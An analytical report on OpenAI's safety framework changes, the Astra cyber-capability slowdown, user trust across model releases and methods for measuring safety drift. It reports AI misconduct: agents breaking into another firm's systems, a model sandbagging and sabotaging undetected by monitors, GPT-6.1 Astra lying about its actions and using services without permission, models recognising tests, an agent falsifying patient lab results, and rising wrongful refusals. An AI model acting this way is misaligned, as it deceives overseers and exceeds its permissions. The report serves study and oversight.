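The change in how the framework treats persuasion is the most relevant to consumer chatbots. A model at the old "critical" level could persuade almost anyone to act against their natural interest. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz cites that definition in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (thezvi) and finds it hard to accept that a framework for severe harm would exclude such an ability. However, an AI safety researcher outside OpenAI told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion is difficult to test before release and vaguer than the danger of a chemical attack.

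OpenAI rated o3-mini "medium" for persuasion in January 2025, according to its *o3-mini system card*. A "high" rating would have required the company to reduce the risk before releasing the model. Three months later, OpenAI dropped the persuasion category. The timing looks bad because it fits a pattern Bogen warned about, in which companies stop prioritising a risk as their models approach it. But the gap between the two levels was large. A "medium" model could match a typical newspaper opinion piece, while a "high" one would rival a person able to change the views of a whole country.

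Nine days after OpenAI dropped the category, it began releasing the update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. Keeping the category probably wouldn't have stopped the release, because OpenAI's sample tests mostly measured whether a model could change people's political opinions, get donations or trick them into clicking a link. One test did involve long conversations with a digital "friend", but it also measured political beliefs.

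Goldman and Kahn also reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models, when it had previously stopped at "medium". The change was smaller than it sounds because OpenAI used to score models after adding safeguards, so a model that began as high-risk could be released once safeguards had brought it down to medium. "High" now describes what a model can do before safeguards. The new weakness is the standard for those safeguards, which must "sufficiently minimize" the risk. ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, considers the new version clearer and better on models that misbehave inside the company, but thinks it "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI doesn't specify how sure it has to be.

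To use the clause on rivals, OpenAI must confirm that the other company has released such a model, announce the change, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of attempts at misuse and the rival's stop 80%. The last condition alone would let OpenAI fall to 81%. The condition on overall risk might prevent that, but it becomes easier to meet once attackers can use the rival's model. A company following this clause would never become the least careful in the industry, but several careful companies could lower their safeguards to just above the worst company's level.

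OpenAI's 2023 framework also called for safety drills at least once a year, partly to test how decisions would hold up against "the pressures of our business or our culture". In 2025, in a change that attracted less attention, OpenAI gave drills a lower priority and turned to continuous attacks on its own safeguards. Those attacks can reveal technical weaknesses, but they don't test whether a manager would cancel a launch the day before it was due.

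Anthropic's reason for withdrawing its promise to pause is serious. If the most careful company stops, the others may build the most capable models and set the norms for everyone else. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic called for a global pause a few months later, which is consistent with objecting to pausing alone. But the argument also suits a company that wants to keep selling, and a promise that holds only if competitors make it too gives little protection when competition is fierce. The policy's wording can't show how much each motive mattered.

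Laws now limit this freedom somewhat. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework to explain how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. It kept the Preparedness Framework for its wider practices, some of which go beyond those requirements.

### Slowing GPT-6 Astra

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out "Critical" hacking abilities in a different model, Astra, which was still in development. Under OpenAI's framework, a model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

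OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had reached this conclusion the night before. It expanded its safety tests and paused any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. Axios suggested this could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks.

The slowdown went beyond Astra. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published by OpenAI, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the newest models OpenAI meant to release. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold. It wrote that the new security measures had caused "great cost and delays" to research, but did not put a figure on the cost.

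OpenAI estimated that ongoing monitoring of its models for dangerous behaviour uses extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored work uses. If it had a fixed amount of computing power for both, it could run only 83% (1/1.2) as much of that work as before. That is a substantial reduction for a company short of computing power.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the announcement. It went first to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users to follow within days, according to Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of trusted testers got access to its most powerful hacking abilities. OpenAI hadn't announced a release date before the slowdown, so outsiders can't tell how late the model was.

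The released model, Astra, was safer than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in most of OpenAI's tests. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's coding tasks, monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) discloses that Astra was harder to monitor. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. OpenAI found these problems mostly when it asked for the behaviour, which made a release easier to defend. Still, the company released a model that was better than its predecessor at evading one of OpenAI's main safeguards.

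The framework's rules were stricter than OpenAI's actions. The 2025 text required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards for that level. OpenAI paused only the work that did not meet its new controls, which satisfies the rule only if those controls count as the required safeguards. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but on 18 August it was still planning the update.

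Safety was probably not the only reason for caution. The July break-in had embarrassed OpenAI, and the US government was already taking an interest in its releases. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that in June officials had asked the company to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and had approved access customer by customer. However, a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had volunteered its plan to delay Astra.

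OpenAI lost little ground to competitors by waiting. The company said Astra surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models (Semafor, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, 2026). Demand was so high that OpenAI temporarily stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 Pro plan (Siddiqui, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, 2026). This weakens Anthropic's case against pausing alone, at least for pauses of a few weeks. An open-ended pause would be much riskier, and in September Altman was discussing one only in coordination with rivals.

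### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra less than four weeks after releasing its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The new model was due in October in ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two evaluations. One tested whether the model did only what it had permission to do, and the other tested whether it reported honestly on what it had done.

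*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model tried to hide what it had or hadn't done during a task and used outside services without asking permission. An assistant that behaved this way on a user's computer might email a customer without approval, then claim it had only written a draft. The model had also become more persistent in finishing its tasks, which is useful unless it takes steps the user hasn't authorised. Jain concluded in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

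In May 2025, after the flattering update, OpenAI promised to treat deception as a reason to block a launch. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest known case of the company keeping that promise. It also counts in favour of the July merger, since Jain worked within the new structure and OpenAI still held the model back. But one case can't show how often safety staff prevail, and OpenAI hasn't said who made the final decision.

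OpenAI gave up an important launch. It could have presented the model at DevDay, its developer conference, but instead spent the day before the conference explaining the model's faults. It still had other new products to sell, because it had launched GPT-6 Astra that month and two smaller GPT-6 models the previous week. The loss was therefore probably much smaller than it would have been for a company whose newest model was a year old.

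OpenAI did release GPT-5.1 in November 2025, although that model also scored worse than its predecessor on two safety tests, for mental health and emotional reliance. OpenAI may have held back GPT-6.1 Astra simply because its decline was larger, but the two cases also differ in who would have noticed the harm. A business soon finds out when an assistant oversteps its instructions and lies about it, and may switch to another provider, whereas a lonely person who grows too attached to a chatbot may keep paying for it. OpenAI therefore had more commercial reason to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra than GPT-5.1.

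Public pressure was also stronger in 2026. The announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, as the industry faced demands for more accountability. OpenAI had good reason to look responsible that week. This doesn't undermine the test results, but it makes the decision weaker evidence of what the company would do without public scrutiny.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had endangered the public by developing advanced AI without adequate safeguards (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026). In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General blames the July break-in on a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its internal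 policies and kept testing despite having evidence that its safeguards were too weak. According to the state, OpenAI has admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

The state makes these allegations "based on information and belief". The count of 80 incidents is hard to interpret without knowing how serious each one was, because a minor breach that a monitor stopped in seconds would be very different from an attack on another company. The state complains that OpenAI refused to provide detailed information about the incidents.

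If the allegations are true, rushed testing can harm people who have never used the product. Looking only at release decisions would also miss this risk, because the July break-in happened during development, before anyone had to approve a launch. OpenAI has since extended its checks to that stage, with an alignment test that a model must pass before staff can use it internally. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published two days after the lawsuit, describes how the company contains and monitors models from training onwards.

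The state's claim about motive is harder to prove than its claim about weak safeguards. The complaint's introduction cites no message in which a manager chose speed over a test. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and a few dozen redacted communications. Test schedules, requests for more time and the replies to them would show whether deadlines overrode safety concerns, and California can also demand them through the lawsuit.

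## How changes between releases affect users' trust

Even a carefully tested release changes a product that people have already learned to use. Their trust in it is effectively a prediction of how it will behave. Someone who has asked a chatbot about their medicines for a year has a sense of how often it is wrong, but that sense comes partly from versions the company has since replaced.

Companies generally benefit when users' trust is high, but users need their trust to be accurate. A person who expects no errors from a chatbot that is wrong one time in ten trusts it too much, and a person who avoids a reliable one trusts it too little. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) calls these mistakes misuse and disuse, terms from 1990s research on automation.

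### What a release does to a forecast

Suppose long use suggests that a chatbot answers a certain kind of question badly 0.5% of the time. The company then releases a new version. If there is a one-in-five chance that the release changed this behaviour, and changed versions fail 5% of the time on average, the user should now expect a failure rate of:

0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.4%

The forecast has nearly tripled, although the user hasn't seen any new failures. If a second release with the same risk follows before the user has learned anything about the first, the chance that at least one of them changed the behaviour is 36%, and the forecast rises to about 2.1%. Each release makes past experience less useful, and this happens faster when a company releases models more often.

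Good experience with a new version can restore a user's trust. Suppose, for simplicity, that any version whose behaviour has changed fails exactly 5% of the time. After 50 good answers from the first new version, the chance that its behaviour changed falls from 20% to about 2%, and the predicted chance that the next answer is bad falls to 0.6%. This only works if the user can recognise a bad answer, and someone asking whether two medicines interact usually can't.

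In this invented example, changes tend to make the product worse. If changed versions failed only 0.1% of the time, the forecast would improve slightly, to 0.42%. Real people also respond less consistently than this calculation implies. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) points out that feedback may leave people's beliefs about an AI system unchanged, shift them too little, or shift them without affecting how much people rely on it.

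### Four kinds of change

A new ability can make failures more harmful even if they become no more common. A chatbot that gets a date wrong is a nuisance, but one that can act on the user's accounts may book the wrong flight. Memory and voice also make failures more harmful, though less obviously. In 2024, OpenAI gave outside testers early access to a voice mode that sighed and paused for breath. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the testers thanked the chatbot more often and told it "I'll miss you" when testing ended. Bad advice, or changes in the next release, can do more harm to someone who feels that way.

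Releases can also remove abilities, or seem to. In March 2023, GPT-4 correctly identified 97.6% of 500 prime numbers as prime, but by June it identified only 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor suspected that GPT-4 had never been able to tell primes from other numbers. Every number in the test was prime, so its score could have fallen just because it went from usually answering yes to usually answering no. If he was right, people who relied on the March version to identify primes trusted an ability it didn't have.

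A model's tone and what it refuses often change at the same time. *When Better Means Less* (2026) compared a late version of GPT-4o with the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 chat models that replaced it. Exclamation marks became up to 33 times rarer. Wrongful refusals rose from 4.0% to 17.7% across the three models, or from 15.2% to 42.8% under a stricter definition. The share of responses with fully original creative content fell from 34.3% to 5.1%, which looks more like a real loss of ability than the prime number results do. Benchmark scores barely differed, and the newer models were better at following a conversation over several turns. The comparison used the API, so ChatGPT's own system prompt may have made users' experience somewhat different.

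### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, with GPT-5 (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch presentation and removed the model for most users the same day.

A protest under the hashtag #keep4o began within hours. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English posts from its first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. One user who ran a creative business called the model a partner and said that losing it without notice was "a huge blow". The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they help explain why some people were angry but can't be used to estimate how many were.

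Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers because customers wanted it. The company said GPT-5 had reduced unhealthy emotional reliance, so it was bringing back a model it considered less safe in that respect. In September it limited the risk by sending some sensitive conversations to a different model, regardless of which one the user had selected. This probably protected some people in distress, but users who chose GPT-4o could no longer be sure of getting its answers, often in the conversations where they cared most about having them.

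On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It said the complaints had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offered more control over warmth and tone, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Most users didn't pay and couldn't choose GPT-4o, so if OpenAI was counting all its users, that figure understates the model's popularity. If there was one subscriber for every twelve users, the ratio reported later in 2026, 0.1% of all users would be about 1.2% of subscribers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), this second removal was likely to be permanent.

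The protest peaked around the retirement. Wu collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and sorted them with an AI model. The most common theme, at 15.3% of the posts clear enough to classify, was how OpenAI had handled the matter and whether people could trust the company. Only 2.3% were mainly about alternatives. People who had quietly switched to another model had little reason to use the hashtag, so the posts overrepresent those who felt they couldn't switch.

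*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) provides broader evidence by comparing Reddit posts before and after each release. After GPT-5, the share of positive posts fell by 3.5 percentage points and the share of negative posts rose by 10.3. After Anthropic's Claude 4, the positive share rose by 5.3 points and the negative share fell by 10.5, largely because a popular coding tool became widely available with it. A new release therefore doesn't necessarily damage trust. Users complained about both the forced switch to GPT-5 and its performance, so the figures can't show how much of the anger OpenAI could have avoided by keeping GPT-4o available.

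Companion apps show a similar pattern on a smaller scale. In *The Day My Chatbot Changed*, Munira and Manikonda (2026) matched 210,840 reviews of Character.AI to versions of its app. The average rating typically moved by about 0.3 stars from one version to the next, and the falls were often larger than the rises. "Bring back old C.AI" was a common phrase in the reviews. Reviewers complained about content filters, but also about advertisements and failed logins, so a bad rating alone is weak evidence about guardrails.

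### Why a safer model can feel like a broken promise

OpenAI judged GPT-5 partly by how seldom it encouraged delusions or dependence. Many people who loved GPT-4o expected something else from a model, such as a warm reply that took their side. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) notes that a less flattering model is not an improvement for people who wanted flattery, and that users' old ways of writing prompts also became less effective. Users could notice the loss of warmth in the first reply, but someone whom GPT-5 steered away from a delusion might never know it had done so.

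Some subscribers also thought OpenAI had broken an agreement. "We paid for model choices, not a single forced funnel," one wrote in a post that Lai reproduces. This objection is reasonable even if GPT-5 was better for that subscriber, because OpenAI could have announced the change earlier without making the model less safe. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found GPT-5 less sycophantic than GPT-4o but still recorded sycophantic behaviour in almost every turn of its test conversations.

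A sudden change is probably hardest on people who depend on a chatbot. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the OpenAI and MIT study that linked heavy use to worse outcomes, measured such dependence before GPT-4o's removal. Its 981 participants talked to ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. Each person was randomly assigned to use text or one of two styles of voice, and to talk freely or on set topics.

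Fang and colleagues found that participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the study lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. These participants also socialised less with other people and showed more signs of compulsive use. These links held after the researchers adjusted for participants' initial scores. People who trusted the chatbot more also tended to be more dependent on it. At ordinary levels of use, the voice versions were associated with slightly less loneliness and dependence than text, but this advantage faded among heavy users.

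Participants chose how long to talk, so the study doesn't show that heavy use caused the loneliness. It also had no comparison group without a chatbot. The average participant used ChatGPT for just over five minutes a day, far less than the people who spent hours with it. The results don't establish whether OpenAI should have removed GPT-4o abruptly or gradually. An abrupt removal could distress dependent users, but a long delay could deepen their dependence.

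### Do people notice when a product gets worse?

Users notice a colder tone at once, but they may not notice wrong answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with chatbots that argued for the right answer always, half the time, or never. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they accepted the reliable chatbot's advice 67% of the time and the unreliable one's 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so participants trusted the reliable chatbot no more than the unreliable one.

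Feedback didn't always stop people from being persuaded either. In the first experiment, with 123 students, a chatbot that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61% of participants on a final question they felt unsure about. Students who noticed the errors couldn't tell whether the chatbot was mistaken or was following instructions to mislead them. If users of commercial products behave similarly, they could keep trusting a product long after a release makes its medical answers worse, but lose trust within a day when a release makes it safer but colder. Public anger would then be an unreliable way to identify which releases deserve criticism.

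People also tend to assume that an update is an improvement. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, asked 280 people to correct a simple game-playing program and gave most of them a choice between its old and new versions. They warned participants that updates could make the program worse. One group watched both versions play on the board where they had given their corrections, and another watched them on a board chosen to show the largest difference between the versions. When the update was harmful overall, the first group chose correctly 42.0% of the time and the second 72.7%. A chatbot is much more complicated than this program, but the result suggests that showing users where a new version behaves differently would help them more than showing them examples of it working well.

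Users' trust also depends on how a product handles its own mistakes. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026) reports an experiment with 120 people in which a friendly chatbot repeated a common health myth, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. The same chatbot, an "expert" chatbot or a web page later corrected the myth. All three corrections worked equally well, but people rated the friendly chatbot's trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7 when it corrected itself and about 4.8 otherwise. Catching an error is a sign of competence in a person, but the researchers had scripted both the error and the correction. A company could therefore win the same trust by having its chatbot admit small mistakes while missing serious ones.

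### Notice, fixed versions, overlap and known limitations

Companies have four main ways to keep users' predictions of a product's behavior accurate. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines what nine companies disclose, all of which sell access to AI models and seven of which also run chatbots. The table combines the paper's counts with OpenAI's handling of GPT-4o.

| Remedy | How it helps | Main weakness | Current practice |
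|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of changes | Users know when old experience may no longer apply | Companies can describe every change as an improvement | Eight of nine publish release notes; two flag changes that affect safety |
| Fixed versions | Old experience stays useful | Old faults stay too | Five of nine document them for developers; none of seven names the exact version behind its chatbot |
| Overlap period | Users can compare versions and switch gradually | A less safe model stays in use | OpenAI gave workplaces longer than consumers |
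| Known limitations | Users can lower their trust where the product got worse | The company chooses what to test | Seven of nine publish safety figures; none lets outsiders confirm that they describe the model in use |

The simplest remedy is to tell users what has changed. In the earlier example, if a credible release note reporting no change in the behaviour cut the estimated chance of a change from 20% to 4%, the forecast would fall from 1.4% to 0.68%. In its January post, OpenAI promised to "always be clear about what's changing and when". In its March note on GPT-5.3 Instant, it said the model would give fewer "unnecessary dead ends" and caveats. Users can learn from this that the model will hold back less, but not whether it will also give more harmful answers.

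Fixed versions suit a business that has tested a model for one task, but they suit a dependent user less well, because a fixed GPT-4o would flatter them indefinitely. Even developers couldn't keep the late version of GPT-4o that many protesters wanted, because OpenAI removed it from the API on 17 February 2026 without publishing a fixed copy. The newest fixed copy available dated from November 2024. A model can also change while its name stays the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports 37 suspected changes across 189 services monitored for just over four months.

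Keeping the old model available alongside the new one would have helped users most in August 2025. Subscribers got six months to adapt to losing GPT-4o, but only because they protested and OpenAI restored it. Business and education customers kept it in custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April 2026, seven weeks after other users lost it, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* still offers some workplaces older models for a limited time. Businesses may need longer because they have built processes around a model, but OpenAI also has a strong commercial reason to keep them as customers. Consumers who moved to GPT-5.1 had to move again on 11 March 2026, less than four months after its release.

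Publishing known limitations does the most for safety because it can warn users about a decline they wouldn't notice themselves. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.1 had scored worse than its predecessor on emotional reliance, but it did so in a technical document that few of the people at risk were likely to read. A short message in ChatGPT, with an example of a conversation the new model handled worse, would have reached many more of them.

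## Measuring whether safety behaviour holds across versions

OpenAI had to give GPT-5.1 and the older model the same test before it could disclose that GPT-5.1 did worse on emotional reliance. Outsiders have made similar comparisons. Some found products getting safer with each version, while others found more harmful answers or unannounced changes. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a new version can improve on one subject and get worse on another, and many of the reported changes are too small to distinguish from chance.

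### A fair comparison

A researcher who wants to know whether an update has made a chatbot's answers about self-harm worse needs answers from both versions to the same prompts, so she has to collect the old version's answers before the company retires it. She should run each prompt several times, because a chatbot's wording is partly random and it may answer a question well once and badly the next time. The same judge, usually another AI model, should score every answer. If the judge is too lenient with both versions, the measured difference between them can still be right, but it will be wrong if the judge misses the kind of answer that changed.

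Two sets of scores will rarely match, even when they come from the same version. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, recommends checking the method with a "null test", in which the researcher takes two sets of answers from a single version, so the true difference is zero. Kaplan did this with 40 variants of two small open models, asking whether they would take more resources or access than a task needed. The two sets typically differed by about 3 percentage points, so a 2-point change between versions in a similar study could easily be noise.

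Most of this noise came from the models' own randomness. The AI judge accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability, so adding questions would improve the test more than a better judge would. Rewording existing questions helps less than adding new ones. Kaplan asked each question in six ways, but a model's answers to the six tended to agree, so in the worst case 180 prompts provided only as much information as 60 independent ones.

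Comparing the versions prompt by prompt also makes a test more sensitive. Suppose the old version fails on 20 of 1,000 prompts and the new one on 40. If the new version fails on the same 20 plus 20 others, 20 results changed and all of them got worse. Chance would produce such a one-sided result about twice in a million tests. If the two sets of failures don't overlap, 40 results got worse and 20 got better, and chance would produce a split that uneven a little over 1% of the time. The totals are the same in both cases, but the first is much stronger evidence of a decline.

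Researchers should also report results for each subject separately. In a preliminary run covering seven traits, Kaplan saw clear shifts in two while the overall score stayed flat. An average could similarly have hidden GPT-5.1's decline on mental health behind its gains on subjects such as hate speech.

### How many prompts a test needs

If a chatbot's failure rate on some subject rises from 2% to 4%, the number of prompts a researcher needs for each version is roughly:

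n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the old and new failure rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real change of this size. With 0.02 and 0.04, the formula becomes:

n = 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0384) / 0.0004 ≈ 1,140

The researcher therefore needs about 1,140 independent prompts per version. With only 100, she would expect two failures from the old version and four from the new one. But two 100-prompt runs of an unchanged chatbot that fails 3% of the time would differ by two or more failures about half the time.

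If each of the 1.2 million weekly users in OpenAI's 2025 estimate of suicidal planning or intent had one such conversation, a rise of this size would mean 24,000 more bad answers every week.

Smaller changes take many more prompts to detect. A rise from 2% to 3% takes about 3,800 prompts per version, and Kaplan calculates that a rise from 0.4% to 0.9% takes about 4,000. Researchers need fewer prompts, and so spend less, if they choose ones that models often fail. About 80 prompts are enough to detect a rise from 20% to 40%. This is one reason many studies use adversarial prompts, written to draw out harmful answers, and report an attack success rate, the share of those prompts that succeed. But an attack success rate of 40% is little help in estimating how often an ordinary user would get a harmful answer.

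Researchers who find no change should report how large a change they could have missed. Kaplan's 30 questions, each in six wordings, were enough to reliably detect a shift of about 3 points in a model that nearly always answered well. For models that answered well less often, the smallest detectable shift was between 6.5 and 11 points.

### Changes that a careful test can miss

Many current models write out some reasoning before they answer, and Kaplan found that this can almost completely hide a change in behaviour. He retrained a small model on 6,000 answers to medical questions, three quarters of them subtly harmful, and compared it with a copy trained only on correct answers. On the questions about taking extra resources, the two models were 1.2 points apart with reasoning on and 30.4 points apart with it off. On new medical questions, the model trained on mostly harmful answers gave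 harmful advice 2% of the time with reasoning and 42% without.

A little reasoning was enough to hide most of the change, even when Kaplan cut it off before the model had finished. The reasoning was about as well behaved as the answers, so it didn't seem to conceal harmful plans. The experiment used a small model and deliberately bad training, so the effect may be weaker in a commercial chatbot. But a company that shortens reasoning to reduce computing costs could expose behaviour that its safety tests missed. Testing a model at both reasoning settings reduces this risk, as OpenAI did when it scored the Instant and Thinking versions of GPT-5.2 separately.

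Models can also recognise tests. Suppose two versions of a chatbot both fail 4% of the time in ordinary conversations but only 1% of the time when they recognise a test. If the old version recognises 10% of tests and the new one recognises 70%, the measured failure rate will fall from 3.7% to 1.9%, while the rate for users stays at 4%. Kaplan cites research suggesting that larger models recognise tests more often, which could make newer versions look safer than they are.

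How often this happens is unclear. Two AI judges rated Kaplan's questions 6 out of 7 on average for how much they looked like a test. But the questions that looked most like a test showed about as much change as the others, so recognition probably didn't distort his results much. Prompts that resemble real messages would reduce the problem, though a researcher can't be sure that a model takes them for real ones.

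### The app and the developer interface

Most researchers test models through the API, because a program can send thousands of prompts that way, while testing an app often means pasting messages in by hand. But the app adds a system prompt, classifiers and account settings, which can change the results a lot.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 through both the API and the ChatGPT app. In 14 scenarios, an AI model played a user with conspiratorial, manic or pseudoscientific ideas for 20 turns, and two research assistants graded each reply. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the app, where it referred the user to outside help 40 times as often. GPT-5 did slightly worse in the app than through the API. Because the difference varies by model, researchers can't apply a standard correction to API results. In the app, GPT-4o showed three times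 as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5, and an API test alone would have made the improvement look even larger.

*Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, June 2026) reports a broader test of consumer apps. In 420 conversations in English and French, an AI model tried to get chatbots to produce content that a proposed Canadian law treats as harmful, such as encouragement of self-harm. ChatGPT produced it in full in 62% of conversations through the API and 38% in the app. Google's Gemini did so in 62% and 67%, a difference of only about three conversations. Meta AI, which had no public API, did so in 5%, because a classifier blocked most attempts before the model could answer. Claude did so in 2% through the API.

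Steel and colleagues couldn't tell whether ChatGPT's lower figure in the app came from extra guardrails, different models or both. The app mostly used the smaller GPT-5.3-mini and sometimes the flagship GPT-5.5, while the API test used GPT-5.3-chat. Using several models also complicates tracking an app over time, since a company can change what users experience by sending more of them to another model, without altering either one. This makes regular tests of the app itself more valuable, because users get whatever combination of models and guardrails the company has chosen that day.

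### Newer versions that did worse

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known early comparison. In addition to the prime-number test, it included 100 sensitive questions that the models were supposed to decline. GPT-4 answered 21 in March 2023 and 5 in June, while GPT-3.5 answered 2 and then 8. Two models from the same company had apparently changed in opposite directions within three months, although the GPT-3.5 change was only six answers and may be due to chance.

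Chen and colleagues also ran an early form of null test by giving the same version of GPT-3.5 an opinion survey twice. The March version changed 2.8% of its answers and the June version changed 7.0%. Between the March and June versions, 27% of answers changed, so randomness explains only a small part of the difference.

Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, gave two generations of models from four companies the same 726 adversarial prompts, half of which included images. People rated the responses for harm more than 82,000 times. The attack success rate rose from 4–7% for GPT-4o to 26–27% for GPT-5, depending on whether the prompt included an image, and from under 3% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 19–20% for Sonnet 4.5. Mistral's models improved but remained the most harmful of the four families, at 50–60%.

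GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 also refused outright much less often than their predecessors. All the prompts were adversarial, so the study can't show whether the newer models also refuse fewer harmless requests, which would be an improvement if the older models had refused too many. The size of the increase is also uncertain. Ford and colleagues describe overall rises of 8% for GPT and 10% for Claude, which don't match the success rates they report. Humans also rated the older and newer models in separate rounds, with 17 raters in the first and 12 in the second, so stricter raters may explain part of the change.

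*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) used an automated search to look for adversarial prompts that worked on each of four generations of Gemma, Google's family of downloadable models. The average attack success rate was 21.3% for the first generation, 19.0% for the second, 33.7% for the third and 12.3% for the fourth. Mitra originally called the changes around Gemma 3 statistically significant, but withdrew that claim in November 2026 because three searches per model are too few to establish significance.

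A simpler test in the same paper gives better evidence of a decline. Mitra sent all four models the same 400 prompts without any search, and the failure rate rose from 5.2% for Gemma 2 to 11.3% for Gemma 3. By the usual calculation, chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. The main doubt is about the judge, a small AI model. A larger model agreed with 74% of the judge's labels in a sample of responses the judge had labelled harmful.

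The Gemma study also shows a weakness of fixed prompts. Prompts found by searching against Gemma 3 succeeded 33.7% of the time on that model but only 2.4% on Gemma 4. A new search against Gemma 4 succeeded 12.3% of the time. A researcher who only reused the old prompts would have greatly overestimated the improvement. It makes sense to keep a fixed set for comparison and also run a new search on each version.

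### Agents with a target to meet

Chatbots increasingly act as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests agents in 40 workplace scenarios where they are under pressure to meet a target and could do so by breaking a rule. In one, the agent has to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualify. One model overwrote the other 25 patients' laboratory results.

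Li and colleagues ran each scenario with two sets of instructions and had four AI models judge what the agent did. They compared nine pairs of older and newer models. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent intentionally broke a rule.

| Product family | Versions | Older model | Newer model | Larger than chance would explain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 4.1 to 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% | Yes |
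| GPT | 5.1 to 5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% | Yes |
| Qwen, small | 3-30B to 3.6-27B | 39.2% | 43.8% | No |
| Kimi K2 | 0905 to 2.6 | 32.5% | 33.8% | No |
| Claude Opus | 4.5 to 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% | No |
| GLM | 4.6 to 5.1 | 30.4% | 25.0% | No |
| MiniMax M | 2 to 2.7 | 42.5% | 35.9% | No |
| Qwen, large | 3-Max to 3.6-Max-Preview | 35.4% | 28.8% | No |
| Gemini Pro | 3.0 to 3.1 | 55.6% | 43.8% | No |

Five families improved and four got worse. Chance could explain a split that even, but not the size of the increases in violations for Grok and GPT. GPT's violations rose from 5 of 80 runs to 17. The improvements in Gemini, GLM and MiniMax are probably real too, since the average severity of their behaviour fell by more than chance would explain.

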